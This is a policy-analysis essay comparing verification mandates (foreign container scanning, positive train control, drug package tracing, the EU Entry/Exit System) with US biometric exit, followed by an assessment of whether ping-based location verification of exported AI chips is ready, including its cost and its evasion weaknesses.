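The delay to biometric exit could be typical of verification mandates or peculiar to American ports. Comparing it only with other failures would make delay look inevitable, so this comparison includes laws that worked. Congress has also required scans of every shipping container in foreign ports, automatic safety controls on trains and electronic tracing of prescription drugs. The European Union has required its own entry and exit system. All four missed their original dates for full operation. Three now largely work, but container scanning never got beyond a trial.

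### Scanning containers in foreign ports

The SAFE Port Act of 2006 required DHS to test, at three foreign ports, whether it could scan every container bound for the United States. In August 2007, two months before the trial began, Congress required scans of all such containers by July 2012, in the same act that set the airport deadline for visa-waiver travellers. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009) notes that the 2007 act did not specify who would do the scanning or who would pay for it. In fiscal year 2008, 611 foreign ports sent 9.8 million containers to the United States.

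In a full scan, a lorry takes the container past a radiation monitor, then past an X-ray or gamma-ray machine that makes an image of the contents. The image is needed because a smuggler can shield nuclear material from the monitor. The two steps together took three to five minutes on average, and an alarm that needed a closer check added five to ten. Equipment broke down at several ports, and some images were poor, but CBP officers in the United States could read the results from Pakistan remotely.

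| Port | Containers sent to the US, fiscal year 2008 | Average share imaged during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 29,191 | 86% |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 188,438 | 78% |
| Southampton, UK | 20,687 | 56% |
| Hong Kong | 894,080 | 3% |
| Busan, South Korea | 720,582 | 5% |

At these rates, the five ports together would image about 247,000 containers a year, or 2.5 percent of all U.S.-bound containers.

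The low figures for Hong Kong and Busan understate what the machines could do. Hong Kong allowed scanning at one of its nine terminals and Busan at one of eight, and both made the imaging voluntary because of worries about radiation. Hong Kong sent about 2,450 containers a day to the United States. At three to five minutes per container, six to nine machines, or roughly one per terminal, could have scanned them all by running around the clock.

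The harder problem was getting the containers to the machines. About half of Hong Kong's US-bound containers came off one ship and waited in the port for another, so they never passed through a gate. The share was 87 percent at Singapore and 99 percent at Salalah in Oman. CBP's acting commissioner testified in 2009 that no proven technology could scan such containers. At Southampton, moving containers from trains to lorries for scanning cost about $60 per container. The terminal operator paid this at first, but the arrangement ended in April 2008.

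Ports cooperated when scanning benefited them. Honduran officials wanted to continue because the images helped them find drugs and other contraband. Hong Kong's officials saw no benefit to their own security and no faster passage for scanned containers, and they let the trial lapse after 16 months. Britain withdrew its customs staff because the work kept them from domestic duties such as looking for drugs. Airlines responded similarly to biometric exit, resisting fingerprinting but later accepting cameras that saved them work.

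The act bars unscanned containers from the country, a severe penalty that the United States could not have enforced without cutting off its own imports. About a sixth of its imported containers came from Hong Kong and Busan alone. The U.S. Code also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security postpone the deadline by two years at a time, as often as necessary, by certifying that at least two obstacles from a list remain. One listed obstacle is that suitable scanning systems are not available.

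By October 2009, almost three years before the deadline, DHS was already planning a blanket extension. Secretary Napolitano notified Congress of the extension in May 2012, arguing that scanning would harm trade and that foreign ports lacked space, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Earlier that year, GAO had reported that CBP had cut the trial from six ports to one. DHS extended the deadline again in 2014, telling Congress that full compliance was "highly improbable, hugely expensive", in a letter quoted by AAPA, the American port authorities' association. A third extension moved the date to July 2018, and GAO testified in 2016 that DHS had still not found a viable way to comply.

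The requirement is still in the Code, but GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) describes DHS officers instead using shipping data to identify high-risk containers and asking foreign authorities to examine some of them before loading. CBP policy requires a radiation scan of every container, but on arrival in the United States.

The domestic scans are a useful comparison because the same agency ran them in the same years. By April 2009, about 98 percent of arriving containers passed through radiation monitors at American ports, where CBP did not need a foreign government's consent. The domestic scans were also easier because they did not include imaging. They are a weaker safeguard, since they could detect a nuclear weapon only after it had reached an American port.

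It is unclear whether scanning abroad would have been worth the money. According to SecurityInfoWatch, studies put the cost of the equipment at up to $16 billion, which Senator Tom Coburn thought modest beside an attack that might cost $1 trillion. At that attack cost, the equipment would pay for itself if it cut the chance of an attack over its lifetime by 1.6 percentage points. But the estimates of an attack's cost that GAO cites start at $58 billion, and at that figure the reduction would have to be about 28 points. Neither calculation includes the cost of staff or delays. In 2009 GAO found that CBP had done no cost-benefit analysis, and it later found the same gap in the exit programme.

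Congress has since set a similar but more cautious goal for land borders. A 2021 act required CBP to develop a plan to scan, by 2027, all vehicles and freight trains entering by land, according to GAO.

### Automatic controls on trains

Positive train control slows or stops a train when the driver is not operating it safely. It resembles a verification mandate because the equipment continually checks the train against speed limits and other operating rules. Unlike an exit record, it also enforces those rules. In 2008, Congress ordered railroads to install it by the end of 2015.

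Parts of the technology already existed, but railroads had to make it work across companies. Amtrak used one system in parts of Michigan, while most railroads on the Northeast Corridor were installing another, according to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. Trains often run on another railroad's track, so their onboard equipment had to work with that railroad's trackside equipment. A railroad that had finished its own installation could therefore still have to wait for another railroad.

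In June 2015 Sarah Feinberg, the acting head of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), told a House subcommittee that her agency would start penalising railroads that missed the deadline in January 2016. METRO Magazine reported that fines could reach $25,000 a day. A railroad fined that amount every day would owe about $9 million a year, a serious sum for a commuter line but probably not for a large freight company.

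The threat did not produce a finished system. Railroads lobbied hard for more time, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Warn Railroads About New Safety Deadline*. In October 2015, about two months before the deadline, both chambers voted overwhelmingly to extend it to the end of 2018, as Reyes (2018) recounted in testimony for the FRA. Up to this point, the history looks much like that of exit controls at land borders, where Congress also did not keep to its own deadline.

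But under the 2015 act, a railroad could get up to two more years after 2018 only if it met six criteria. For commuter railroads, ExpertClick's *December 2020 is the Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2019) lists installing all the hardware, acquiring the radio spectrum, training the employees and starting tests. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Background* explains that the extra time covered only certain "non-hardware, operational aspects", so a railroad couldn't use this second extension to put off buying the equipment. The FRA also warned of fines of at least $5,000 a day for failing to submit a plan by January 2016, so it could act against a railroad long before the final deadline.

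The outcome was in doubt until late in the process. In early September 2018, GAO found that only one of the 40 railroads then covered had applied for an extension, and that it was unclear how the FRA would treat those that failed to apply. ENR's *Railroads Meet Train-Systems Deadline* reports that just four of 41 had finished by the end of that year. The others had done enough to avoid penalties. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the controls were operating on all 57,536 route miles that required them. The work had taken twelve years and finished five years after the original deadline.

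Railroads had to pay for the equipment, with some public help. Congress set aside $250 million for fiscal year 2018, and by August the FRA had awarded $203.7 million of it to 28 projects, according to ENR. At the end of September, the controls were running on 71 percent of the freight miles covered by the law but only 26 percent of the passenger miles. Commuter railroads are mostly public bodies with tight budgets, so lack of money may explain part of the gap.

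It is hard to say what finally made railroads finish. Fines probably mattered, but railroads had faced them in 2015 as well. The clearest change was that Congress had made further time conditional on installing equipment, and it did not move the deadline again. A more sceptical reading is that once railroads had bought and fitted the hardware, finishing cost less than lobbying for another delay. Even on that reading, the conditions contributed, because they made railroads buy the hardware by 2018.

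### Tracing packages of medicine

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 is the closest of the four to a register of exported AI chips, since it requires goods with serial numbers to be tracked from one company to the next. Each prescription drug package carries a barcode with a product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. When a wholesaler sells the package to a pharmacy, it also sends an electronic record of the sale. A pharmacist who suspects a fake can check the serial number and the record.

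The record has the same limit as an airline's passenger list. It can show that a pharmacy bought a package with a particular number, but not that the package is still on the shelf or that nobody has copied its barcode onto a counterfeit.

Barcodes were an old technology by 2013. The difficult part was getting manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies, many of them small businesses, to exchange records in a format that everyone's software could read. Congress allowed ten years for this and phased in the requirements, with the electronic exchange of package-level records due last, in November 2023.

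Ten years was not quite enough, and in August 2023 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put off enforcement until November 2024, a delay that National Law Review's *Exemptions from the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* calls a stabilization period. The FDA then gave companies temporary exemptions, with end dates that depended on their place in the supply chain. Manufacturers and repackagers had until 27 May 2025, wholesalers until 27 August and larger pharmacies until 27 November. This order made sense because a pharmacy can't receive electronic records until its suppliers can send them.

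The wholesalers' trade association told Healthcare Packaging in 2025 that the exemptions were meant to keep data failures from disrupting the supply of medicines. By then the manufacturers' and wholesalers' exemptions had expired on schedule, and the industry appeared ready. The association had an interest in presenting its members as prepared, but the FDA did not extend those exemptions.

Small pharmacies are the exception. The FDA first exempted them until November 2026, and its *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* now gives the date as 27 November 2027, fourteen years after the act became law. The exemption covers pharmacies whose owners employ no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. The agency wants time to finish assessing them and hold a public meeting about the findings. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) attributes small pharmacies' difficulty to having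 fewer resources to build or adopt the necessary systems.

ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* stresses that the exemption covers only specified requirements and does not suspend the whole act. The exemption still matters for security, because a seller of counterfeit drugs could look for pharmacies that are not yet exchanging full records, much as an impostor could choose a flight without cameras.

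The FDA could have enforced the law on time, but pharmacies might then have had to turn away genuine medicines because of a missing data file. As with the ban on unscanned containers, strict enforcement would have hurt the people the law was supposed to protect. The FDA applied the law to the companies that were ready and kept postponing the date for the rest. DHS, by contrast, gave every foreign port the same extension.

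### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The European Union adopted the law for its Entry/Exit System in 2017. The system replaces passport stamps for visitors from outside the EU, who may generally stay up to 90 days in any 180-day period. On a first visit, an officer records the visitor's passport details, facial image and fingerprints. On later crossings, the officer should only have to check these records, and the database counts the days the visitor has stayed.

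The EU's Entry/Exit System is the best available test of the argument that American ports were not ready for biometric exit, because Schengen countries already checked passports on departure. They still took almost eight years to switch the system on. When the EU postponed it in January 2023, IATA and other industry groups listed unresolved problems, including too little automation at border crossings and too little national funding for trained staff. The planned launch date of 10 November 2024 was the third to be missed, according to Which?'s *Only 11% of us understand what the EU’s huge rule change means*.

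The EU then phased the system in instead of starting everywhere at once. From 12 October 2025, border authorities had to register a growing share of eligible travellers. By February 2026 the required share was 35 percent. It rose to 50 percent on 10 March, according to International Airport Review, and to 100 percent on 31 March. The European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) declared the system fully operational on 10 April at all the EU's external crossing points except those of Cyprus and Ireland.

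Queues grew as the shares rose. ACI EUROPE's *Review of Schengen Entry-Exit System urgently needed to avoid systemic disruptions* (2025) reported waits of up to three hours in December. By July 2026, airports were reporting up to five hours at peak times, according to DW's *EU border check system causes summer travel chaos* (2026). These are worst cases, not averages, and they come from an industry that bears much of the cost of delay. But the complaint seems reasonable given how much longer each check takes. *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026) reports that the time to process a passenger rose from 20 seconds to 90. If 200 visitors arrive on one flight and five officers are on duty, the last visitor now clears the border after 60 minutes, compared with about 13 before.

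Airlines for Europe (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that registration takes only 70 seconds on average when the system is working at full capacity. Even at that speed, the same five officers would need 47 minutes to register the passengers on the same flight. Border authorities needed either several times as many officers or machines that could do much of the work.

The queues should shorten as more visitors return and need only a quick check, but the travel sector was still calling the waits "unacceptable" on 2 December 2026 (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*). The industry objects to how governments introduced the system. In *Open Letter to President of The European Commission*, Georgoutsakou, Jankovec and Reynaert supported the system's aims and asked for a more flexible timetable.

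Until 6 September 2026, governments could pause biometric checks when queues became too long. *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reported in August that authorities were switching the system off when it was overwhelmed. Nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, asked to keep the right to pause, but the EU let it expire, according to *No more opt-outs for airport queues* (Corry, 2026). On the first day after it expired, Prague reported queues of 150 minutes and Paris reported waits of 41 minutes. Such a large difference under the same rules suggests that local staffing and layout matter a great deal.

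The "fully operational" EES also has exceptions. At Dover, where French officers check passports before travellers board ferries to France, biometric checks had still not begun on 7 September, according to *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today* (Rowland, 2026). Many of Dover's passengers arrive in cars, and CBP has also failed to make biometric exit work for people in vehicles.

By late September the system had made 210 million registrations and border officers had refused entry to 70,000 people, according to Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026). That is about one refusal for every 3,000 registrations. Officers also refused people when passports were stamped, before the new system, so the total does not show how many refusals the system added. In August the Commission counted more than 1,500 people refused as serious security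 risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026). That figure is more telling, though an ordinary passport check might have caught some of them too.

Europe's records also have gaps. Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) describes travellers who appear to have broken the 90-day rule because the system missed their departure. They are in the same position as the Brazilian engineer, although the border they left through had officers and booths. Pausing the system at busy times may be one cause. Nobody has published an error rate, and EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026) mentions only dozens of complaints to the consumer group Which?. But if half of the 210 million registrations were departures, missing one in a thousand would leave about 105,000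 people with a false record.

Europe still introduced biometric exit at most of its borders in under nine years, which the United States has not done in thirty. This is good evidence that existing departure checks make biometric exit much easier, though not quick, since Europe needed nearly eight years to launch its system.

### What the finished systems had in common

The table adds US biometric exit to the four other mandates, dated from the 2004 act that clearly required it.

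| Mandate | Technology when ordered | Who paid | Who had to act | Penalty for lateness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container scanning abroad (2007) | Scanners worked, but not for containers moving between ships | No payer named; US agencies covered most of the trial | 611 foreign ports and their governments | Ban on unscanned containers, with unlimited extensions | Never beyond a trial |
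| Positive train control (2008) | Partly developed; no common system | Railroads, with federal grants | About 40 railroads | Daily fines | Complete in December 2020, five years late |
| Drug tracing (2013) | Barcodes mature; shared data exchange was not | Companies | Drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies | Enforcement under drug law, which the FDA postponed | Larger companies covered by late 2025; small pharmacies exempt until November 2027 |
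| EU Entry/Exit System (2017) | Biometric readers mature | EU and national governments | 29 countries | No automatic penalty | Operating since April 2026, with long queues and some gaps |
| US biometric exit (2004) | Fingerprint readers worked, but not on moving cars | Disputed; some dedicated fees from 2015 | CBP, airlines and airports | Usually none | Most air travellers; trials at land borders |

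The maturity of the devices does not predict the outcome. Train control probably needed the most new engineering, yet it is the only one of the five that is complete. Container scanners and fingerprint readers worked from the start, but officials could not fit them into busy ports without causing delays. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a technology works where people have to use it than whether it exists.

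Differences in funding and authority fit the outcomes better. Container scanning and biometric exit have gone the longest without being completed, and Congress ordered both without settling who would pay for them. The United States also had no authority to make foreign ports scan containers. Railroads and drug companies had to comply at their own expense, and most eventually complied after winning delays.

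The effect of penalties is harder to judge. The one mandate that was fully completed carried daily fines, but Europe's system started without them, and the harshest penalty on paper, the ban on unscanned containers, achieved almost nothing. A government can fine one late railroad while the others keep running, but turning away ships from Hong Kong and Busan would hurt its own importers, so the ports had little reason to believe it would enforce the ban.

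The terms of the extensions may have mattered as much as the penalties. A railroad had to show that it had installed equipment to get the last two years of its extension. To extend the container deadline, DHS only had to certify that the obstacles remained, so a lack of progress became a reason for more time.

Public pressure may instead explain the difference. Train crashes kill people and make the news, whereas GAO knew of no case of anyone smuggling a weapon of mass destruction in a container. Regulators and legislators may have tried harder to prevent a harm that voters had seen. Biometric exit could also have lacked public pressure, since few people notice a missing departure record.

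Five cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly because container scanning had nearly all the disadvantages at once. The cases were also selected by judgement. Mandates that succeed on time attract fewer audits and news reports, so relying on well-documented cases probably makes lateness look more common than it is. These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate for verification laws in general.

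Comparisons within a single mandate are better evidence, because the law and the period are the same. Freight railroads were well ahead of passenger lines in 2018, and large pharmacies had to comply two years before small ones. In both cases the group that fell behind probably had less money for compliance, and extra funding might have helped it more than an earlier deadline or a larger fine. Container scanning is different, because Hong Kong could afford the machines but saw no reason to use them.

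## Whether chip location verification is technically ready

Chip tracking, like container scanning, could turn out to work but be hard to use in practice. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, calls location verification "proven technology". The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Both are partly right, because the method relies on well-understood physics, but there appears to be no published test of it on a large number of chips whose owners were trying to cheat.

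### How a timed reply limits distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the servers that time a chip's reply landmarks. Ping-based location verification has four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key, which is a long number, inside the chip.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
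3. The chip uses its key to sign the challenge and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from something holding that chip's key, and the elapsed time limits how far away it can be.

The owner cannot prepare an answer in advance because each challenge is new. A computer near the server could relay the challenge to a chip in another country, but the measured response time would include the signal's trip there and back.

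Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to cover the distance twice. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, then

greatest possible distance = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100 × *t* kilometres.

A round trip of 3 ms therefore puts the chip within 300 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 ms to answer a server in Singapore, even over a straight cable. The table shows what other round-trip times to the Singapore server would imply about a chip's location.

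| Fastest reply | Greatest distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | Singapore, or nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 3 ms | 300 km | Almost as far away as Kuala Lumpur |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Jakarta, but not mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Shenzhen, or somewhere closer with a slow connection |

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since congestion and indirect cables can also cause delays. The server can therefore send many challenges and use only the fastest answer. If each attempt has a one in five chance of an unusual delay, and the delays are independent, the chance that ten attempts are all delayed is about one in ten million. In practice, congestion can last for hours, so spreading the attempts over several days would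 help.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond is an assumption about the cable. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, which would allow a reply from Shenzhen in just over 17 ms. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed. A 3 ms reply would then put the chip within 450 km instead of 300, which would still easily rule out Shenzhen.

The method is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 2 ms reply to a server there would not show which country the chip was in. IAPS estimates that timing can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal covers 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so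 a small unexplained delay can cause an error that large.

IAPS distinguishes locating a chip anywhere in the world, which is hard and still has unsolved problems, from showing that a chip is not in a restricted country, which is easier. It thought the easier check was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, and illustrated it with real ping data for Japan and China, which are separated by sea.

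Even the easier task needs servers in the right places. *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an estimate of "several dozen" landmark servers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats. Fifty servers, each covering a 300 km radius with no overlap, would cover about 14 million square kilometres, or less than a tenth of the world's land. Several dozen could be enough if the operator put them near large data centres, but a customer building somewhere new might need a new server first.

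### How other methods compare

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, judged methods of location verification on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, these mean that someone other than the chip's holder can confirm the result, the location is precise enough to be useful, the result is hard to fake, and the check can be repeated. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

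The table compares the main methods on those criteria. The overall verdict is CSET's, but the individual entries draw on strengths and weaknesses that IAPS and other researchers describe.

| Method | Can an outsider verify it? | Accuracy | How hard is it to fake? | Can it be repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Only by trusting the chip's own report | About 3 to 100 metres | Easy | Yes, where the signal reaches |
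| Inventory records | Only by trusting the documents | The address on file | Easy for a determined smuggler | Yes |
| Video checks | Yes, if the auditor directs the camera | One building | Moderately hard | Yes, at some cost |
| Physical inspection | Yes | One rack | Hard, but possible | Yes, at high cost |
| Ping-based checks | Yes, through the signature | About 20 miles at best | Hard, if the key is safe | Yes, almost continuously |

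Satellite positioning is far more accurate than timing, but a receiver inside a data centre may get no signal, and the chip would have to report its own position. IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can give a receiver a false position. Locating chips from nearby Wi-Fi or mobile networks would usually require an added antenna, and those signals are also insecure.

Inventory records have the same weakness as airline passenger lists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates export paperwork low for effectiveness because companies can forge documents or hide behind complex ownership structures. It rates video inspections medium. An auditor can ask the person holding the camera to walk to a particular rack, but the company could still stage the scene or generate the footage with AI.

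CSET found mail-in chip inspections insufficiently secure, but Avellar and Grunewald give a high rating to a similar idea, in which the customer must return a random chip at short notice. The short notice may explain part of the disagreement, because it would give a smuggler less time to bring a chip back. But a customer could keep a few genuine chips in the right country and hope the inspector asked for one of those.

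A recent criminal case shows how physical inspection can fail, even though it seems the obvious standard for judging other verification methods. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

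This is much like the borrowed airline ticket, because the inspector was checking a label that anyone could attach to something else. A ping-based check would have done better, since a replica has no key and could not have signed a challenge. It would have shown that the servers in the room were not responding, though not where the real ones were.

### What it would cost

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much ping-based checks and physical inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips they would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This makes sense because another ping costs almost nothing, while another inspection requires sending someone to a data centre. But the results depend on assumptions about how often each method catches a smuggler, and nobody has measured that for ping-based checks. CSET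 still recommends inspections to follow up leads from pings.

It concludes that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024, estimating that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats the IAPS figure rather than providing an independent estimate.

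I think $1 million is too low for a national system. Divided among 50 landmark servers, it comes to $20,000 each over several years. That might pay for the machines and their connections, but it leaves little for protecting them, keeping a register of chips or employing people to deal with unexplained results.

A much higher cost could still be reasonable. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that price, about $37,500 per chip, the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China would be worth about $17 billion. A system costing $100 million, a hundred times the IAPS estimate, would cost 0.6 percent of that. Nobody knows how much smuggling the system would stop, so the comparison doesn't show that it would be worth the money, but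 the cost of servers is unlikely to make it unaffordable.

### The case that the technology is ready

Ping-based checks can be built with existing technology. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls the methods for showing where a chip has gone mature, and companies already use ping timing to check that data stay in a particular country. Recent AI chips can also prove their identity by signing a message, a feature called attestation. IAPS concluded that the method probably required no new hardware, only software on the chip and a network of servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe a prototype on Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, and list ping-based checks among the measures that the government or companies could introduce in about a year.

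*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates the method's feasibility as high but estimates that it would take two to four years. Counting from the paper's publication in June 2025, a system would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2029. The estimates may differ partly because countries checking an arms-control agreement would want more certainty than a US agency looking for leads.

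Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is also in use, covering more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to the company's announcement on 30 November 2026. Nvidia will require it for companies outside the United States that rent AI chips to others, known as "neoclouds". Customers install a small program on their servers. Nvidia describes the service mainly as a way to inventory chips, monitor their health and check their integrity. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that the location software measures the communication delay with Nvidia's servers and can indicate which country a chip is in.

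Nvidia's fleet intelligence tool is the best evidence that the method can work outside a laboratory. It shows that a company can collect data from many chips in different places, and that many customers will accept the software. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and its agent is open source, so customers can inspect what it does.

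Voluntary use of the software so far does not show that it can catch a smuggler, because a company that has moved chips illegally has a strong reason not to install it. TechSpot points out that the customer also manages the software agent. DHS's airport kiosks had a similar problem.

The size of the service is hard to interpret too. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has checked the numbers, and that Nvidia has not said what share of its chips the service covers, when the new requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse. The 100,000 figure is less than a quarter of the number of chips in the smuggling estimate. Nvidia's announcement also does not specify how many of the 100,000 have had their location checked by timing, rather than only appearing in an inventory.

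### Keys, connections and older chips

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract the key it uses to sign its responses. Another device in a permitted country could then sign responses for a chip that was elsewhere, and the timing would look correct. This is a serious weakness because a smuggler always has physical access to the chip.

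The proposed solution is to identify each chip by a hardware "fingerprint" instead of a stored key, much like the change from passport numbers to faces at the border. In small tests, the method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. Before a regulator could rely on it, someone would have to show that the fingerprints remain stable as chips age and that other equipment cannot imitate them.

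A fast private connection could also defeat a limit based on the usual internet delay. IAPS notes that a private fibre line can carry signals faster than the ordinary internet, where routing and congestion add delays. Suppose replies from Shenzhen to Singapore normally take 45 ms, and the regulator treats anything below 40 ms as proof that a chip is outside China. A chip in Shenzhen with a very direct connection could pass. A limit based on the speed of light avoids this problem, but more honest customers would then fail unless the operator put servers closer to them.

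A chip's owner could also evade the location check if they can replace the chip's software with an older version that lacks it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100 appears to have protection against this, but that the protection is probably not secure enough and new chips could be needed. Nvidia's service supports attestation only on its newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to daily.dev. The H100 prototype shows that an older chip can answer a timed challenge, but it does not show that Nvidia's current service could verify the H100s Nvidia has already sold.

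An update could bring some older chips into the system, but their owners would have to install it. Companies might do so if it made future purchases easier, but someone holding smuggled chips would gain nothing from it. The system would therefore miss most of the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China. It could still reduce later smuggling, and it would become more useful as companies replaced old chips.

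CSET and Avellar and Grunewald both argue that a verification method can be useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, even if some smugglers can still evade it. If defeating the system cost $5 million, that would exceed the value of a 100-chip shipment worth $3.75 million, but it would be less than 2 percent of the value of the $300 million Russian deal. The largest smuggling operations matter most to export controls, and they could most easily afford the expense. CSET could not say how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

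### Chips that do not answer

A chip must be switched on and connected to respond to a ping, so, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, ping-based checks reveal little while chips are being shipped or stored. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives someone a chance to divert it. If a regulator allowed 90 days for delivery and installation, a smuggler could have that long before anyone noticed that a chip had not reported.

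Some legitimate data centres also have no outside connection, usually for security. The Center for AI Safety responds that the bill would allow periodic audits at such sites. This exception is sensible, but it brings back the cost of inspections, and a smuggler could avoid the pings by claiming to run an offline site.

A silent chip is as ambiguous as a visitor's missing departure record. The chip may be in China, or it may be broken, in a warehouse or waiting for a replacement cable. Suppose a register contains a million exported chips, smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them, all now silent, and 3 percent of the rest are silent for innocent reasons. The system would list 49,400 silent chips, of which only about 40 percent had been diverted, so officials who treated every silent chip as smuggled would be wrong about most of them.

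The list would still be more useful than CBP's list of suspected overstays, because chips are usually shipped in groups. If all 8,000 chips in one shipment fail to report, a regulator can investigate them as one large case. A few failures scattered across a working data centre are probably due to repairs. IAPS expects that regulators would prefer to monitor groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper, and suggests watching for chips that used to report and have stopped.

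Location verification only works if someone keeps a register of where each chip should be and updates it after resales, repairs and legitimate moves. If a company moved 5,000 chips from Singapore to Tokyo and nobody updated the register, the pings would correctly place them in Tokyo, but the system would still raise an alarm. Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors depend on the same records, because they can't find missing chips without a list of the ones that should be present.

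### When the location is right but the user is wrong

One of the strongest criticisms of the bill, published by Tech Policy Press in May 2025, argued that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale". The argument is less convincing now that Nvidia collects data from more than 100,000 chips. Checking every few days, rather than in real time, would also be enough to detect most diversion.

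Its other objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it, is more durable. A chip in Singapore could be providing cloud services for an American company, or it could be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Even a perfect ping would give the same result in both cases. A Chinese developer who can rent computing power abroad does not need to smuggle chips.

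This is a limit on what location can show, so more accurate timing would not help. The US government has started to address the problem separately. According to Martin, BIS issued rules in November 2026 meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Enforcing those rules requires information about customers and what they run, similar to what banks need to know about account holders, and timing measurements cannot provide it.

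The objection shows that location verification can't be the only safeguard, but it is a weaker reason not to use it at all. The owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, and the owner's government can enforce its laws where the chip is housed. Neither is possible with a chip in China. If better location checks pushed Chinese developers from buying smuggled chips to renting foreign ones, regulators would still have a problem, but they would have more ways to deal with it.

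### What a large trial would have to measure

The prototype and Nvidia's service don't show the two most important error rates, which are how often the system would wrongly flag a chip that was in the right place and how often it would miss a chip that someone had moved.

Nvidia may already have enough data to estimate how often timing checks would raise false alarms. If its customers agreed, it could run the checks for several months on chips whose locations inspectors had confirmed, then publish how many failed. The sample would have to include ordinary buildings with poor connections and sites near borders, not only large data centres close to a landmark server. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips failed in a typical month, officials would have 1,000 cases to explain, although many would probably share a cause.

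Missed diversions are harder to measure because nobody knows which customers, if any, have cheated. A trial would have to create known cases. Organisers could move test chips to places unknown to the system's operators and let security experts with physical access try to make the chips appear to be somewhere else. If the system detected the move at all of 59 independent sites, the organisers could be 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 95 percent of similar attempts. Testing 59 chips in one building would not justify that confidence, because they would share the same connection and probably the same weakness.

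The organisers would also need to define success in advance, which DHS failed to do in its 2009 fingerprint trials. A system for generating leads could tolerate some misses, but one that automatically disabled chips would need an extremely low rate of false alarms, since a mistake could shut down an innocent customer's data centre. CSET recommends a testing period before BIS settles on a method. The tests would be much more useful if someone other than the chip designers ran them and published the results.

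## Whether the agency and the companies would carry out a chip tracking law

The Chip Security Act would not require anyone to use ping-based checks, even if a trial showed that they worked well. The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce choose the method, and later drafts have widened that choice. Its effect would therefore depend on how BIS wrote and enforced the rules, and on the chip companies, mainly Nvidia, which would run many of the checks.

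### From a 180-day order to the defence bill

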